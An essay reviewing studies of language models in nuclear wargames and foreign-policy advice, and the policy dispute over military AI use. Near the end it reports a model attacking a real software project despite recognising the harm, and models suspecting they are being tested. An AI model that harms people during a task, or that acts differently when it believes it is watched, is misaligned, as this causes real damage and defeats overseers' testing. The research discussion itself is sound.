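In wargames, models have to choose actions as well as predict them. In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run an imaginary country for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models they tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases with nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that hadn't been trained on human feedback.

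Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether an ordinary user could prevent this. They reran the game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They lowered its *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, and added a few lines to its instructions.

At the default temperature of 1, the average escalation score was 6.37. Lowering the temperature enough to remove almost all randomness cut it to 3.33. At the default temperature, asking the model to balance its goals against the risk of provoking its opponents lowered the score to 4.61, and asking it to write down strategies for de-escalation lowered it to 2.76, a fall of 57%. The model took about six nuclear actions across ten ordinary games but none with the de-escalation instruction. Giving it a short summary of academic research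 on escalation barely helped.

So much of this model's escalation came from chance and from what its instructions left out. Elbaum and Panter go further and call demands to restrict models in national security work premature. That is too strong a conclusion from one small model in one game. They also measured only escalation, not whether countries achieved their aims, so a country that surrendered on the first day would score very well. A model that escalates less because somebody told it to isn't necessarily better at judging when escalation is dangerous.

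In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced what it intended to do, and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, usually against military targets. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and a rule that simulated accidents turned it into all-out war.

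The rules of the game strongly favoured escalation, so these numbers don't necessarily show terrible judgment. A person who wanted to win would probably have used nuclear weapons too. On each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Threats to destroy cities counted for much less until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which was a reason to use one. The scoring had no penalty for deaths. The models didn't see the numbers behind the scoring, but they could see how the territory changed. The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, each leader read that failure to strike first "means certain destruction", and in another that backing down would drive away allies.

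Payne answers that the design can't explain everything, because models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. When Claude played Gemini in that scenario, the crisis spiralled within 16 turns. The models do seem to have different tendencies, but their behaviour also depends heavily on the situation. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in only one of its six games without a deadline, but in all eight games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not be the whole cause, because those eight games also had different stories and higher stakes.

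The models' predictions of each other in the games are better evidence of poor reasoning. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve, and GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but still predicted restraint. Both models expected their opponent to keep acting as it had in earlier turns, even though the approaching deadline gave it a reason to change. This mistake doesn't depend on how the game awards territory, and an intelligence analyst could easily make it about a real government. But nobody has run the same games with people, who might do no better.

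### The same question five times

A newer study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models without the game and its scoring. It used 151 short scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model advises a nuclear-armed country and chooses among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers asked every version of each question five times.

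Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. GPT-5.2 took part in both this study and Payne's, so differences between models can't fully explain the contrast. The greater number of chances to use nuclear weapons in a game explains only part of it. A model that chose nuclear use 2% of the time, independently on each of the 16 turns in an average game, would do so at least once in about 28% of games, whereas GPT-5.2 did so in 64%. Much of the remaining difference presumably comes from Payne's rules and scenarios, and from the way each side's moves provoked the other.

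Nuclear threats were more common, and they varied with details of the question. The table below brings together what changed escalation in the three experiments:

| What changed | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Much less randomness | Mistral-7B | Escalation score fell from 6.37 to 3.33 |
| An instruction to consider de-escalation | Mistral-7B | Escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76 |
| Scenarios with a deadline | GPT-5.2 | Games with nuclear use rose from 17% to 100% |
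| Advising North Korea instead of the United States | Average of eight models | Nuclear threats or use rose from 10% to 31% |
| Added sentences about national survival and a strategic nuclear strike | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Nuclear threats or use rose by 8 points |

The difference between countries could reflect prejudice or good use of context. Countries have different nuclear weapons policies, and some models mentioned these policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues don't call the difference a bias, because that would require knowing what each country ought to do.

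The models often answered the same question differently from one run to the next. A model's five answers all matched on only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

This inconsistency arises partly from forcing the model to make a single choice. Suppose a model picks one of two options 60% of the time and the other 40%. If it is asked five times, all five answers will match only about 9% of the time, even if 60:40 fairly reflects the evidence. A military officer who asks once gets one recommendation, with no sign that the next run might have given another. Asking several times, or asking for the arguments on each side, would reveal this.

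The fixed options also left out reasonable answers. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of the answers about escalation. They also chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating under certain conditions, an option diplomats would probably want too.

It seems likely that the high rates of nuclear use owe more to the scenarios, rules and instructions than to a general failure of reasoning. This is only partly reassuring, because real crises also have deadlines and frightening intelligence reports, and a staff officer may unintentionally write a prompt that pushes towards an attack as hard as Payne's did. If wording affects a model's estimate of hospital prices, it can presumably affect its military advice.

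### What the tests leave out

Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, argue that models are unusually hard to test on foreign policy, for three reasons. First, multiple-choice questions need a complete list of options, but nobody can list every move available to a government. Second, we can't be sure what the right judgment was, because governments hide their intentions and we can't observe what would have happened under a different policy. Third, people disagree about what success means, since a government may want security, allies, trade and re-election all at once.

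A search for existing tests screened the titles and abstracts of nearly 80,000 publications from 2018 to April 2026 and found 12 that evaluate AI for foreign policy. The proportion is tiny mainly because the search covered so much unrelated AI research, but 12 is still very few. Governments may also have run secret tests that a search like this can't find.

Almost all of this work measures what a model does by itself. In a ministry or a headquarters, a model's answer would go to a person, who might correct it, ignore it or trust it too much. A mediocre forecast with a clear explanation of what would change it could be more useful than a slightly better forecast with no explanation. Pozniak and Sania want tests to reward answers that make trade-offs clear and preserve uncertainty. They also point out that if several allied governments rely on the same model, they may all make the same mistake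 at once, which a test of one model's average accuracy wouldn't show.

They propose dividing the work into smaller tasks that researchers can test, and having people combine the results. Anthropic's account-linking and photograph tests already look like this. It is harder to see how to divide up the most important judgments. A model might correctly summarise every report about a military build-up and estimate the cost of reversing it, but that would still leave open whether the government means to attack.

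### Is delay or unreliability the greater risk?

Governments are pushing ahead with military AI before better tests exist. The US Defense Department's January 2026 AI strategy aims for an "AI-first" fighting force. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes the strategy as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (*Alignment* means that an AI system pursues the goals its operators intend.) China's military is also trying to build language models into its command and intelligence systems, so a country that waits can't assume that its rivals will wait too.

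Whether the department is right depends a lot on the task. If a model suggests where a photograph was taken and an analyst checks the answer, a mistake does little harm, while a long delay could do a lot. The department's argument is much weaker when a model's mistake could kill somebody before anyone has checked the output. Comparing the risks of mistakes and delay requires an estimate of both, and tests with invented protesters and imaginary countries can't provide those estimates.

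Anthropic and the department disagreed about which uses of Claude to allow. According to the court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar terms, and two days later it refused. In March he declared that Claude posed a significant risk to the department's supply chain, and the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

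CNAS attributes the dispute partly to different views about how to deal with unreliable or misaligned models in military use. That disagreement explains a ban on autonomous weapons better than a ban on mass surveillance. An autonomous weapon that misreads its surroundings may kill the wrong people. A more reliable model would reduce that danger, but it would also make mass surveillance easier. If Mythos Preview can link a person's accounts in minutes, the main objection to using it on a whole population is that it would correctly link so many people's accounts.

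The courts have since disagreed about the department's response. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold Claude's exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, Bot Mutiny reports. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). These cases concern what the government may do to a supplier,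 so they won't settle whether Claude, or any other model, is reliable enough to control a weapon.

CNAS agrees with the department that the matter is urgent, but it expects trust to replace ability as the main limit on military AI. Until recently, models weren't good enough to analyse complex intelligence or run a cyber operation by themselves. As they improve, commanders will want to give them more data and more freedom to act, and will need to know what goals the models are actually pursuing.

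The paper distinguishes a misaligned system from one that is merely unreliable. In 1991, a timing error in the software of an American Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi missile that killed 28 soldiers. Engineers can trace and fix an error like that, but a neural network has no list of rules for them to inspect. If it has learned the wrong goal, greater ability may make things worse, because a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets will find more of them as it improves.

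Testing may not reveal the problem, because a model may suspect that it is being tested. CNAS notes that on some alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with under 10% for its predecessor. Military work also requires some of the behaviour that developers train models to avoid, such as deceiving an enemy or withholding information from a colleague without clearance. Whether deception is acceptable depends on who has authorised it and who is being deceived, and a model has to judge both correctly every time.

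The evidence since March supports part of this forecast. Mythos 5 is very good at identifying people and breaking into systems, and it attacked a real software project even when it could identify the attack as harmful. More ability wouldn't have fixed that. But limited ability still weakens models' political judgment. Some models missed the meaning of a military build-up, or an opponent's reason to change course before a deadline. They misjudged the evidence rather than pursuing the wrong goal, and a well-intentioned adviser could have made the same mistakes.
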